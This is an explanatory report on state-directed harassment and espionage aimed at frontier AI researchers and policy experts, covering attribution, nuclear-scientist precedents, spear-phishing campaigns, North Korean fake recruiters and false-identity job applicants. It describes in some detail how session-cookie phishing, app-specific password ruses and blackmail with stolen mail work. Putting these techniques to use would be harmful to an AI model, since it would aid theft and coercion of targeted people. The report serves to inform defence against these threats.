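# Protecting frontier AI researchers from state-directed harassment: attribution, harm and safeguards

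## Why states target AI researchers, and what counts as state-directed harassment

A frontier AI researcher is a person who develops, tests, secures or studies the most capable AI systems in a company, university, institute or government. Some governments want what these researchers know, and prosecutors, employers and security companies have accused several of these governments of targeting the researchers directly. State-directed harassment means repeated hostile acts against a person that a government orders, pays for or knowingly steers in order to frighten, wear down or compel them.

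Public evidence about AI staff is thin, and most of it consists of press reports, indictments and security companies' findings from 2026. Anyone studying the problem therefore has to draw on evidence about better-documented groups, such as exiles and nuclear scientists, which does not always apply to AI staff.

### Why so few people matter so much

Perhaps a few thousand people worldwide know from experience how to build or secure a frontier model, though there is no firm count. In *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, the legal scholar Frazier (2025) names computing power, data, algorithms, energy and talent as the five inputs to AI progress. He argues that governments and companies guard the first four with export controls, trade-secret law and physical security but leave talent exposed. His best evidence that talent is scarce is DeepSeek, the Chinese company that surprised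 American competitors in early 2025 with models built by about 200 researchers. He also cites signing bonuses of $100 million that Meta reportedly offered to OpenAI staff. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whose staff Meta was trying to hire.

Staff are also a possible route to the model weights, the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, and of less than half a cent for having a model process a thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief who gets the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Nobody can memorise terabytes of weights, so employees matter here because they hold passwords and permissions. Methods are easier to remember, and RAND observed that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer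 to memorise.

A third reason is influence on policy, which makes targets of people who have never worked on a model. *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes phishing aimed at US policy researchers, in which the attackers impersonated prominent people and then tried to get into the researchers' cloud accounts. An analyst who advises on chip exports may know what a government is about to do, even without access to model weights.

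### Collecting, compelling, deterring

A state may target a researcher to collect information, to recruit or compel the person, or to disrupt the work and deter others from it. These aims lead to different behaviour, because a state collecting information generally wants to go unnoticed, while deterrence works only if people notice it.

For people in the AI field, collection is best documented, in cases such as the phishing that DiMolfetta describes. Recruitment is harder to see from outside. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a news agency's summary of a New York Times investigation, recounts how a woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division at a New York gym, claimed to come from a town near his own, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He felt uneasy and reported her. Google's security staff later told him she was most likely a spy, and a second person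 confirmed his account to the newspaper, but the public evidence does not establish that she was one.

Compulsion appears so far to be mainly a worry. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned in its filing for a stock-market listing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join. The company also wrote that applicants using false identities had already targeted it. The warning about pressure carries less weight than the account of false applicants, because Anthropic must disclose that risk to investors whether or not anyone has tried it.

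The nearest case of harassment as deterrence involves a defence supplier and remains an allegation. Miller's *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine* reports that a US prosecutor says the indictment of Igor D'iu concerns a state-sponsored operation to "target and harass" employees of a technology and defence company.

A state can also pursue more than one of these aims in turn against the same researcher. It can steal emails and then use an embarrassing detail from them in a threat. If the researcher refuses a recruiter's offer, the recruiter may settle for frightening them.

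### The human routes RAND listed in 2024

RAND's report looked at theft of weights, and most of its 38 "attack vectors" are technical. Five involve people, and they remain a useful record of what specialists already expected in 2024:

- **Bribes and cooperation.** Someone pays or persuades an employee to help, often without the employee grasping what the help is for.
- **Extortion.** Someone threatens the employee with physical, legal or financial harm, or threatens their friends and family.
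- **Candidate placement.** A state trains a person who then gets hired in the ordinary way.
- **Organisational leverage.** An investor, donor or partner gains a hold over the whole organisation and uses it to demand access.
- **Organisationally approved access.** Some or all of the leadership knowingly lets the outsider in.

Of these, extortion overlaps most with harassment. RAND added that the person making the approach need not admit to working for a government and can invent a cause that suits the target. For example, an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast might meet someone who claims to be trying to slow it down.

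RAND built the list from literature and interviews with 32 experts, two of them specialists in insider threats. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking, but their views on human intelligence varied widely. RAND's examples of the five human routes involved victims such as spy agencies, the US Navy and Motorola, but no AI developers. The list therefore shows that such methods work on organisations with secrets, but RAND had no data on how often states use them on AI companies.

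### The parts of the definition

Three things have to be present before the term state-directed harassment applies.

Repetition means more than one hostile act against the same person, whether directly or through their family. Different kinds of acts can form one series, such as a break-in, a late-night call and a false complaint to an employer. Hostile purpose means that whoever is behind the acts wants to frighten the person, exhaust them or make them comply. Direction means that a government ordered the acts, paid for them or knowingly steered them.

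State-directed harassment is narrower than "state threats", a term now common in British policy. *Old Wine, New Bottles?* (Redhead, 2025) defines state threats by four criteria: severity (hostile acts short of war, or acts that subvert peacetime rules), source (a state starts or encourages them), character (covert, deceptive, coercive or otherwise underhand) and intention (deliberate, politically motivated damage to another state's interests). Espionage, sabotage and election interference all qualify. Redhead lists espionage and the intimidation of dissidents as separate areas, but the harassment of an AI researcher doesn't fit neatly into either. The state picks the researcher for what they know, as it would an espionage target, but treats them as it would a dissident.

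Ordinary espionage, then, usually lacks the purpose of frightening anyone. The woman at the gym, if she was a spy, was spying.

Transnational repression, a government's effort to silence or control people beyond its borders, uses many of the same methods but starts from a different grievance, such as political speech. For example, the US Department of Justice has alleged that two men enlisted helpers inside the United States to stop a critic of Xi Jinping from protesting at a summit in November 2023. A Chinese-born engineer in California could face both kinds of pressure at once, for signing a petition and for refusing to share code, and it may be impossible to tell which of the two prompted a particular threat.

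In insider theft, the employee is the perpetrator. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan* sets out fourteen counts against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, over the company's AI secrets. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026, IANS reports, and the Justice Department said he had taken more than 2,000 pages for the benefit of China. This doesn't establish that China ordered the theft, and the charges did not depend on anyone having intimidated him. If someone had threatened his parents to make him copy the files, he would have been both a thief and a victim of harassment.

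Crime and activist intimidation can look identical to state-directed harassment from the target's point of view. A blackmailer wants money, and private individuals have attacked AI executives out of anger at the technology. These acts are state-directed only if a government is behind them, and suspicious circumstances do not prove that. A former OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia is accused of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, but he has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged him with acting for any government. However, Redhead finds that states increasingly hand hostile work to outsiders, so a suspect's criminal record does not rule out a state client.

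### Where "directed" begins

A government's role in an attack can range from trying to stop it to carrying it out. *Beyond Attribution* (Healey, 2012), a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, divides this range into ten levels of state responsibility. Healey was writing about cyberattacks and wanted policymakers to focus on which nation to blame rather than on who carried out an attack. His levels also apply fairly well to threats and stalking. The right-hand column applies the definition above to each level.

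| Healey's level | What the government does | State-directed? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Helps to stop the attack | No |
| Prohibited but inadequate | Wants to stop it and cannot | No |
| Ignored | Knows and does nothing | No |
| Encouraged | Urges others on as a matter of policy | No |
| Shaped | Gives some support to attackers who run their own operation | Only if it knowingly pays for the hostile acts |
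| Coordinated | Suggests operational details to the attackers | Yes |
| Ordered | Tells proxies to act on its behalf | Yes |
| Rogue-conducted | Loses control of its own personnel, who act without approval | Not at first |
| Executed | Uses its own forces, under its direct control | Yes |
| Integrated | Combines its own forces with proxies | Yes |

In this report, harassment is state-directed if it is at the level "coordinated" or above, meaning that the government knowingly steers it. A state that merely lets patriotic hackers torment a researcher for months may be behaving disgracefully, but that harassment falls below the threshold. Others set the threshold lower. For example, interface's *Cyber Red Flags*, a later analysis of cyber operations, counts everything from "encouraged" upward as state-backed. That suits a diplomat deciding whether to protest, but it is less useful to a researcher,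 because what they can expect next depends a good deal on whether someone with funding is directing the harassment.

The rogue level sits high on Healey's scale because the culprits are officials, even though their superiors did not order the acts. Redhead found that hostile acts also arise from senior officials acting on their own initiative. If the superiors find out and let the acts continue, the answer in the table changes to yes. An intelligence agency that picks its own targets within its ordinary remit is not rogue, and its choices count as the government's.

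Australia's 2020 position on legal responsibility, reproduced by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, attributes to a state the acts of its own organs, of bodies exercising governmental authority, and of outsiders under its "direction or control". This legal test comes close to the line in the table, though a state can be legally responsible for officials who disobeyed it.

### Three cases

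Suppose a government sends a researcher a phishing email that claims to come from a conference organiser and links to a false login page. This is espionage rather than harassment, because it is a single act meant to collect information. Sending the same email to 200 colleagues doesn't change that, because harassment requires repeated acts against one person. Even twenty such emails to one researcher would not be harassment if the sender only wanted a password. It becomes harassment when the sender uses what they stole against the researcher, for example by sending messages that quote their medical records and hint at publishing them.

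A foreign institute with government money might invite a researcher to lecture, offering business-class travel and a generous fee. Redhead sensibly treats friendly acts that create a dependency as a vulnerability somebody may exploit later, but not as a threat without evidence of malign intent. Most such invitations are genuine, and a definition of harassment that included them would cast suspicion on ordinary academic life, and probably on some nationalities more than others.

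Waiting for evidence has a drawback, though. RAND described adversaries who create leverage by persuading someone to do a small improper favour and then threatening to expose it. A researcher targeted this way would recognise a trip as the first step only afterwards. Only the threats that followed would count as harassment, but the trip would become part of the evidence about who made them.

A contractor may exceed a state's orders. For example, an intelligence service pays a private investigator to find out where a researcher lives and works, and the investigator also leaves dead animals on the researcher's doorstep. The service ordered the surveillance, which is itself hostile, but nobody in government asked the investigator to terrorize the researcher. The first time this happens, leaving the animals is the contractor's own crime, although it was committed during a state's espionage.

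If the service hears about the animals and pays the next invoice without complaint, it is knowingly paying for intimidation, and the acts from then on count as directed. If the original instruction was to "make her want to leave", the animals fall within it from the start. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codified the rules on state responsibility, asked a similar question in its commentary on those rules: was the unauthorised act incidental to the mission, or did it clearly go beyond it? The evidence on all these points is in messages between client and contractor, which the target will almost never see.

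### The nuclear precedent

States have targeted scientists before. The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark describe their data on nearly 100 instances of "scientist targeting" between 1944 and 2025 in Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*. They count scientists whom a state captured, threatened, injured or killed to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction, so the figure is not a death toll. Frazier restates it as more than 100 nuclear scientists, which turns instances into people and rounds the number up. The data start with the Allied and Soviet race to seize German physicists. At least four countries targeted scientists from nine national programmes. The United States and Israel allegedly carried out the most attacks, and Britain and the Soviet Union were also responsible for some.

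Israel killed scientists on a much larger scale in June 2025, during its twelve-day war with Iran. Jordan and Whitlark count at least 14 nuclear scientists killed, and Israel claimed responsibility at once, whereas its earlier operations had been covert. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* identified 19 dead. Eleven were on a list from the Israeli military and had an average age of 60, and Iranian media named eight more. One of the eight was the wife of a listed scientist. Another was a prominent AI expert, who may have died only because a neighbouring building exploded. Israel also used social media to threaten a far larger group of scientists, warning that they would be killed if they worked on nuclear weapons.

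Analysts disagree about whether killing scientists works. The Institute argues that Iran's programme was so secretive that only a few people understood all of it, so their deaths destroyed knowledge no archive could restore. Jordan and Whitlark, in the Georgia Tech article, point out that thousands more scientists may work in Iran, that killings make martyrs, and that a frightened government may want the bomb more. The Institute's argument is stronger on short-term delay. Neither side could know so soon after the war whether Iran will end up without a weapon, which was the purpose of the killings.

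The comparison with Iranian nuclear scientists fails in several ways as a guide to what AI staff face. The Iranian scientists worked for a state on a secret weapon, while most AI researchers work for private companies on products with both civilian and military uses. Killing a physicist can destroy knowledge that no one else has, whereas an AI model's weights remain on the servers if an engineer is killed. A rival state also has more to gain from copying an AI lab's work than from stopping it, so it has more reason to steal the work or recruit the staff than to use violence. Frazier argues from the nuclear cases that AI experts need protection, but he cites no instance of a state killing or injuring anyone over AI work.

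A closer precedent dates from 1980, when Israel's intelligence service allegedly bombed the home of Mario Fiorelli, an Italian engineer, and the offices of his firm, as a warning to Europeans working on Iraq's nuclear project. Fiorelli worked for a private company and lived in a third country. Intimidation would probably work better against AI staff than it did against Iran's physicists, because AI researchers can resign and quickly find other jobs, whereas an engineer in a state weapons programme may be unable to quit.

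## Phishing, impersonation and stolen accounts

Most of the public evidence that states target people in the AI field concerns phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or install malicious software. Spear phishing is phishing written for one person or a small group. A successful attack results in an account compromise, meaning that someone else controls the target's email, cloud storage, phone, bank or social media account.

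Most of this activity is espionage under the definition above. It matters for harassment because a stolen mailbox can supply material for threats months later, and because the target usually can't tell how the thief plans to use it.

### What the target sees

The first message in a phishing attempt usually looks plausible to its target. In July 2025, for example, specialists in trade and US–China relations received an invitation to a closed-door briefing, apparently from the US-China Business Council. People in such jobs often get genuine invitations of this kind. Proofpoint, an email security company, attributed the message to a China-aligned hacking group. That summer the same group also impersonated John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China. According to Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025), fake Moolenaar emails went to government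 agencies, business groups, law firms, think tanks and at least one foreign government.

The attacker often then corresponds with the target for a while without asking for anything. The law firm Paul Hastings describes Iranian hackers who pose as journalists or scholars and sometimes stage a conversation among several invented people, and a North Korean group whose members pose as reporters seeking comment. An expert who has answered a few sensible questions gets used to the correspondent and may stop wondering whether the person is real.

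After a fortnight of polite contact, the attacker asks the target to do something minor, such as sign in to see a document or send a code so that a meeting can go ahead. By then, it would be rude to refuse.

People may not notice that their account has been stolen, because the password still works and mail keeps arriving while someone else reads it. Some find out from their email provider, and others when a colleague asks about a strange message.

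A victim's colleagues may be the next targets, since a message from a friend's real account passes almost any check. In CyberScoop's *Unusually patient suspected Russian hackers pose as State Department in 'sophisticated' attacks*, Keir Giles, a British expert on the Russian military, recalls that in a round of attacks in 2024, hackers took over the accounts of people he dealt with and used them to target him. He was frustrated that the owners were too embarrassed to talk about it, which limited what anyone could do in response.

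### The 2024 emails to OpenAI staff

In May 2024, someone claiming to be a ChatGPT user with a technical problem emailed a small number of OpenAI employees a file called "some problems.zip". OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) explains that anyone who opened it would have seen a list of plausible error messages. Meanwhile, malicious software would have given the sender control of the computer, including the ability to take screenshots and copy files.

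Proofpoint's *Security Brief*, published the same month, counted fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation, which it did not name. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) described such a small and precise campaign as rare. The AI organisation was almost certainly OpenAI, because the month and the file name match, and the picture of the email in OpenAI's description came from Proofpoint. Anyone counting attacks on AI staff should therefore treat the two descriptions as one campaign.

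The sender also asked to be connected with "technical personnel". This may have been meant to get the attachment to an engineer even if someone in another job received it first, because a helpful colleague would have forwarded it.

The attack failed, at least against work accounts. A source outside the company warned OpenAI, whose security team then contacted the employees and found that existing filters had stopped the emails before they reached corporate inboxes. The hackers also wrote to personal addresses, and it is less clear what happened to those messages. OpenAI says in general terms that its systems blocked the emails, but a company's filters don't normally cover an employee's private webmail.

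Both companies were careful about attribution, meaning who carried out the campaign and who ordered it. Proofpoint found signs that the operators worked in Chinese and thought they were probably after non-public information about generative AI, but it could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence. OpenAI, relying on the same outside source, wrote of a "suspected China-based adversary". The malware is weak evidence by itself because, according to security researchers at Cisco Talos, it derives from a program whose code has been public since 2008.

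Proofpoint also noted that on 8 May 2024 Reuters reported American efforts to limit Chinese access to generative AI. But Proofpoint's own list of evidence shows that analysts first observed the malicious files that same day, so the news story is very unlikely to have prompted the campaign. The tightening of restrictions over a longer period might have.

Nothing about this case suggests harassment, since the senders made no threats and wanted the software to run unnoticed. OpenAI later found that people using ChatGPT accounts on the same infrastructure had asked what topics would interest government employees and how to reword a job recruitment message. The group was apparently preparing to deceive more people, and fake recruitment is a common fraud in its own right.

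### Posing as AI policy experts in 2026

The phishing of AI policy researchers that DiMolfetta reported came two years later. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) was the first public report on the China-aligned group responsible, which the company calls TA419. The group had been trying to steal logins since at least April 2025, according to Mascellino's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (2026). It targeted staff of think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan.

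In February 2026 the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and wrote to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. The subject line was "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude" (Markovic, 2026, *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts*). The US military's use of Claude was then being hotly debated in public, so an analyst would have had good reason to expect Anthropic to want outside opinions.

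A second series of emails began on 8 July. The hackers first posed as Lynne Parker, a former principal deputy director of the White House's science and technology office, and then as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist who also works on foreign policy. They invited recipients to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to contribute to a Senate committee's report on AI export controls and supply chains. Markovic notes that these first emails contained no malicious links. Only people who replied got a link, supposedly to more information, which led to a fake sign-in page for OneDrive, Microsoft's file-storage service.

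This page could defeat a one-time code. It passed whatever the victim typed straight to Microsoft, which would accept the login because the password and code were both genuine. The hackers were after the session cookie, a small piece of data that a website uses to recognise a browser that has already signed in. With a copy of it, they could enter the account without logging in themselves. Mascellino writes that the page also ticked "Keep me signed in" so that the stolen session would last longer. Passkeys, a newer way of signing in, resist this trick.

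AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), a Reuters story, reports fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations. Proofpoint declined to name them, but Reuters identified one as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a centre on media and technology at the University of Pennsylvania. He had received an invitation from "Parker" to join a new AI policy project. Engler said the email "felt slightly, nebulously off", so he asked others in the field and learned that the sender was an impostor. The real Parker knew of two people, including Engler, who had received such messages. The true total could be higher than Proofpoint's count, since the company can only count the attacks it sees.

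Otto (2026) notes in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* that Proofpoint did not say whether anyone lost an account.

Proofpoint connected the group to China through its malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets, which match the known interests of Chinese intelligence. Mascellino reports that Proofpoint believed the campaigns "likely" served Chinese intelligence gathering, but Otto notes that it did not directly link them to the Chinese government. Headlines about "Chinese spies" overstated this finding. China has long denied conducting cyber espionage. The evidence makes it plausible, perhaps probable, that the group was working for the Chinese state, but it does not show who ordered the campaigns.

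The evidence about the hackers' purpose is better. The targets worked on regulation, export controls and national AI strategy, and AsiaOne quotes Proofpoint as saying this suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". Such an interest points to espionage. The hackers tried to seem friendly, and a recipient who never replied would have had no reason to feel frightened.

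Parker is a different kind of victim, because the hackers used her name without needing her account. Such impersonation can hurt her work, since colleagues may start to doubt her genuine invitations. But the hackers seem to have used her name mainly because others trust her, and there is no sign that they wanted to wear her down. This assessment would change if they had used her name to send insults or false confessions to her colleagues.

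### How Keir Giles gave away a password

Unlike Engler, Giles didn't notice that something was wrong, although suspected Russian hackers had tried to deceive him many times before. Giles is a senior consulting fellow at Chatham House, a British think tank, and doesn't work on AI, but his case shows better than any of the AI cases how a careful expert can lose an account.

On 22 May 2025 he received an email from "Claudie S. Weber", supposedly a US State Department official, who wanted to consult him. BeyondMachines, a cybersecurity site, counts more than ten exchanges over the following weeks. According to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Bypass Gmail MFA With App-Specific Password Ruse*, the campaign's messages were in flawless English and were copied to four State Department colleagues who did not exist. They arrived during US East Coast office hours.

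The State Department's mail server accepts every message, even those to addresses that do not exist, and the hackers probably knew this, according to forensic investigators at Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. So the fact that Giles received no error message did not show that the official addresses were real, though most people would have taken it as confirmation.

"Weber" eventually persuaded Giles to create an app-specific password and send a screenshot of it. Google generates these sixteen-character passwords for older programs that can't handle a second login step, such as entering a code from a phone. A program with this password can read the owner's mail without that step. Because Google had issued the password Giles sent, "Weber" didn't need to steal his main password or fake a Google login page. Citizen Lab's investigators, who reported the case in *Same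 Sea, New Phish* (2025), had not seen the method before.

The hackers got into Giles's accounts. Google noticed, sent him a security alert and locked both him and the hackers out. How much they had copied by then is not public. Even after Giles posted about the attack on social media, the fake official kept writing to him, complaining of technical difficulties and asking him to be patient a bit longer.

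He told CyberScoop that he still found nothing implausible in what the hackers had done. They had not rushed him, and most security training teaches people to look for pressure to act quickly. He was annoyed that Google had not warned him about the risks of app-specific passwords, but Google said it does send such warnings. Both may be right, since someone who believes he is following an official procedure could easily click past a routine notice.

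From April to early June 2025, the same hackers used this method on prominent academics and critics of Russia, Google's analysts told The Hacker News (2025). Google could not give an exact number, but one of its engineers said the attacks were not widespread because each took so much time. Google describes the operator as backed by the Russian state, but according to Citizen Lab, Google has only low confidence in the operator's link to APT29, a hacking group that belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

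This case comes closer to harassment than the AI cases do, because the attackers targeted Giles repeatedly and the campaign singled out critics of the Russian government along with academics. But Giles said he was "fairly relaxed" about it and described no threats. On the public evidence it was espionage, or at least the theft of his mail for a purpose outsiders don't know.

### Why personal accounts are attractive

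Giles had no company security team to call. He was paying for Google's business email service and thought this entitled him to an explanation, but he says Google closed his account for "security violations" and gave him little help. An engineer at a large AI company is better protected at work, but may have no more help at home than Giles did. Many policy researchers have little protection at work or at home.

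Attackers target private email accounts partly because they are less well defended than work accounts. A private account also often gives access to a person's other accounts, because banks, shops and social networks send password-reset links to it. And an engineer who moves from one AI company to another loses the old work account within a day but keeps the private one, with ten years of correspondence in it.

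A researcher's private email account holds medical letters, bank statements, a visa application, the addresses of parents abroad and arguments with a former partner. Little of this helps anyone build a model, and it is useful mainly to someone who wants to recruit, compel or frighten the owner. A thief who wants research results would generally prefer the work account, which holds more technical secrets, although a hacker may also choose the private account because it is easier to get into.

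### How stolen mail becomes leverage

A blackmailer threatens to reveal something the target wants to keep private unless the target hands over information, stays silent or resigns. Sex and money are the obvious subjects, but for an AI researcher, more mundane material such as a breach of confidentiality may work as well. Suppose an engineer once forwarded a confidential document to her private address to read on a train, or complained to a friend at a rival company about an unreleased model. Her employer might dismiss her for either. A stranger who has the email can threaten to tell her employer unless she agrees to a small request. This resembles the trap that RAND described, in which the adversary first persuades someone to do an improper favour, but here the mailbox already contains evidence of misconduct.

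A thief who wants to discredit an expert, or make an example of them, can publish all the stolen material at once and never make a demand. A thief who wants obedience has to keep the material back, or release only a little to show that the rest exists, because no one can threaten to publish what is already public. Publication also harms everyone who wrote to the target in confidence. Some of them may blame the target, and others may stop writing.

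Leaked material may include forgeries. Giles told CyberScoop that he expected the hackers to leak what they had taken, mixed with false and altered material. His prediction doesn't show what they intended, but such a leak is hard to rebut because the genuine messages make the forged ones believable. If the victim denies a particular sentence, readers may assume that the rest is true. Checking thousands of emails would take weeks, and by then most people would have made up their minds.

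Giles published the story himself before anyone could leak anything, and John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab praised him for it. Going public takes away some of a blackmailer's power, at least the power to threaten to reveal the break-in. It helps much less if a researcher's mailbox contains someone else's secret or evidence of a breach of contract, and probably not at all if the researcher's visa depends on an employer who would read the leak.

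None of the campaigns described here is publicly known to have led to blackmail of an AI researcher. The idea that attackers could use stolen accounts to threaten researchers is an inference from what mailboxes contain and how coercion works in other settings.

One finding about exiles and journalists makes the inference more plausible. Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales* (2026) describes a China-linked group that probably only breaks into email accounts. It suggests that the group may hold a specific contract for this within a system that uses civilian companies, while other groups carry out surveillance and coordinated harassment. If this is right, studying the break-in alone would reveal little about its purpose, because the people who steal the password might have no interest in frightening anyone and might not know who will receive the stolen emails.

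### What would show an intent to intimidate

An intruder who wants to frighten a target has to let the target know about the theft. The best evidence of that intent a target is likely to see is therefore a message that uses the stolen material, such as one that quotes a private letter or attaches a photograph from the target's cloud storage. The message need not contain a demand, since a note that only mentions a daughter's school has little use except to frighten.

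Messages sent from the target's own account can show the same thing. A thief who uses the account to send colleagues another phishing link is still trying to steal. But sending them abuse or a fake resignation letter gains no access, so the most likely purpose is to hurt the owner.

The motive for publishing stolen mail is harder to infer. A leak timed for the day before the target testifies to a parliament, or one that contains forged passages about the target's private life, points to an attempt to silence or disgrace that person. A release of hundreds of people's mail may have another purpose, such as embarrassing a government. Altered documents at least show malice, since a spy who only wants information has no reason to change them.

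Some signs that an attack was meant to intimidate are weaker evidence than they seem. A break-in that sets off alarms may be a deliberate warning or just clumsy. The target's past criticism of the government in question also means little, because critics often know things that the government wants to learn. The target's fear is a real harm, but it does not establish what the attacker intended.

Instructions from a government client to "make him stop" would show that a state directed the harassment. Targets hardly ever see such messages, which become public, if at all, through a leak, a defector or a criminal case. Without them, investigators can look for a link between the stolen mail and the threats. If a threatening message contains a document that existed only in the stolen mailbox, whoever wrote it got the document from the thief, directly or through others. That still doesn't prove that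 a state was involved, because a criminal can buy stolen mail and demand money for it. The evidence for state direction is stronger if the demand would benefit only a government, such as a demand that the researcher withdraw a paper on export controls.

What now looks like espionage against Giles would become harassment if a doctored leak were followed by threats that quoted his mail, and the earlier break-in would then count as part of that harassment. The same applies to the policy experts TA419 approached. If any of them replied and signed in, the hackers may still have a copy of their mail.

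## Fraud, fake job offers and forged documents

A government can use fraud to raise money, to gain access to a company, or to wear a person down with debts, false reports or a ruined reputation. Security companies blame North Korea for a great deal of fraud aimed at money or access, and its hackers mainly target software developers and their employers. The best evidence of fraud meant to wear people down concerns China, and the targets were dissidents and other critics of its government.

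Ordinary criminals use many of the same tricks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group, very likely in Cambodia, that invented at least six law firms, made a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association and posed as the FBI's internet crime centre. The group wanted fraud victims to pay a fee to recover their lost money, and nothing suggests that a government was involved. A forged document or an impersonated official is therefore, by itself, poor evidence that a state is responsible.

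### Sham interviews

Security companies call North Korea's fake-recruiter campaign "Contagious Interview". To a developer, it looks like a normal, slightly flattering job search. A recruiter gets in touch, or the developer sees an advertisement, and the company seems to exist. According to Sophos' *NICKEL ALLEY strategy*, one group working for the North Korean government often creates a LinkedIn page for the invented company and an account on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. During the interview process, the candidate has to run code that installs malicious software, perhaps presented as a skills test.

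Fake job offers now include AI jobs. Validin's *Inside DPRK's Fake Job Platform Targeting U.S. AI Talent* (2025) describes an entire fake recruitment site, which imitated the genuine hiring platform Lever, according to a CNN story carried by the Californian broadcaster KION. One of the fake site's vacancies was for a product manager working on Anthropic's Claude. Validin's chief executive, Kenneth Kinion, told CNN that the hackers avoid an employer's defences by running the hiring process themselves. He said candidates who think they are taking a normal coding test are "far more likely to run whatever the interviewer sends them".

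Job seekers probably also make good targets because they have something to hide from their employers. An engineer who runs a stranger's code on a work laptop while looking for another job may not want to tell the company's security team.

The campaign is large, but its size is hard to measure. SentinelOne's *Contagious Interview* counted more than 230 victims between January and March 2025 and put the true number much higher. It attributed the activity with high confidence to North Korean operators. Munene's *Fake Recruiters Linked to North Korea Hit 3,100 IPs* reports that another company, Recorded Future, counted more than 3,100 targeted internet addresses connected with AI, cryptocurrency and finance firms. The two figures can't be compared, because Recorded Future counted targeted addresses rather than victims. Neither figure shows how many victims worked on frontier models.

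It is also unclear whether the hackers care about AI at all. Sophos says that the group it follows wants cryptocurrency, and a job at Anthropic would attract plenty of developers who own some. If that is the motive, the Claude vacancy was just good bait. But the security company Trend Micro finds that the hackers also look for developers who hold the signing keys that prove software is genuine, or who have access to the automated systems that build and release it. Someone with that access could get into an employer's products, whatever the hackers originally wanted. In March 2026 Trend Micro found more than 750 infected code repositories, some belonging to established software organisations. A developer who works with one of these repositories may be exposed without ever speaking to a fake recruiter.

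Meeting a recruiter in person may not prove that the recruiter is genuine either. A reporter for the online publication Indicator went through one of these hiring scams and found that it used hired go-betweens, who may not know whom they are helping. Such go-betweens are still unusual in sham interviews. In a separate scheme that lasted months, however, North Korean hackers sent people to a conference before stealing nearly $300 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency company. AI researchers also tend to trust people they have met at conferences.

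All this is theft. The hackers have no reason to frighten a developer who is about to run their code, and there is no sign that they pick individuals in order to torment them, though a victim who loses their savings may well feel persecuted.

### Applicants under false identities

North Korea also uses the reverse method, having its own workers apply for remote jobs at Western companies under false names, mainly to earn salaries for the regime. Nisos, a company that investigates such schemes, warns that employers who hire these workers also risk data breaches and theft of intellectual property. The same worker can draw a salary for a year and then copy files before leaving.

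On 24 June 2025, Nisos interviewed a suspected North Korean operative by video for a "Lead AI Architect" post. The applicant's résumé repeated language from the job description, including a passage about evaluating AI agents. During the interview, the applicant kept looking away from the camera, and some answers could have come from a script. Nisos also asked a made-up question about a hurricane.

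Fortune (2025) describes typical fake applicants to cryptocurrency companies as having very American names, generic profiles and home addresses in remote places. Harrison Leggio, who co-founded one such company, asks candidates to say something negative about Kim Jong Un before he will arrange an interview. This may catch some North Koreans, but the other signs are weak because many honest programmers live in the countryside, have generic profiles and look away from the camera when they are nervous.

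For AI companies, the most direct evidence is one sentence from Anthropic's 2026 securities filing, which Constantin quotes. The company wrote that it had been targeted, and expected to "continue to be targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". The sentence doesn't mention a state. North Korea's record elsewhere doesn't show who applied to Anthropic, since an applicant might also lie about who they are to get around sanctions, hold two jobs at once or hide a criminal record.

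A fake applicant deceives the employer and usually does nothing to any particular researcher. But if the applicant used a real engineer's identity, the engineer might later have to explain a job they never held to a tax office or a future employer. This would be a serious harm, though a side effect of the fraud.

### Paid consulting

OpenAI banned a small group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, whose users drafted emails in the name of "Nimbus Hub Consulting", supposedly a Hong Kong firm. The emails offered to pay state-level US officials, and policy analysts in business and finance, for consultations on interpreting policy. The users wrote their instructions to ChatGPT in the simplified characters used in mainland China and mostly worked mainland office hours.

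The drafts followed much the same plan. They presented the firm as an authority on geopolitics and told recipients that their public-sector background made them ideal for the work. They promised good pay, with bonuses for performance and referrals, but described the work only vaguely, often as relaxing and confidential. They also tried to move the conversation quickly from email to a video call. One user asked for help installing software that swaps faces in live video, so the caller might have been disguised.

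OpenAI thought the approach resembled recruitment by a foreign intelligence service, but called this only a "possible intention". It found no evidence that anyone replied and could not tell whether the users had sent the emails. Many genuine consulting firms also flatter experts and pay them well for an hour's conversation. OpenAI suggests checking whether the offer has things an impostor finds hard to supply, such as a defined role, a verifiable employer and a normal rate of pay.

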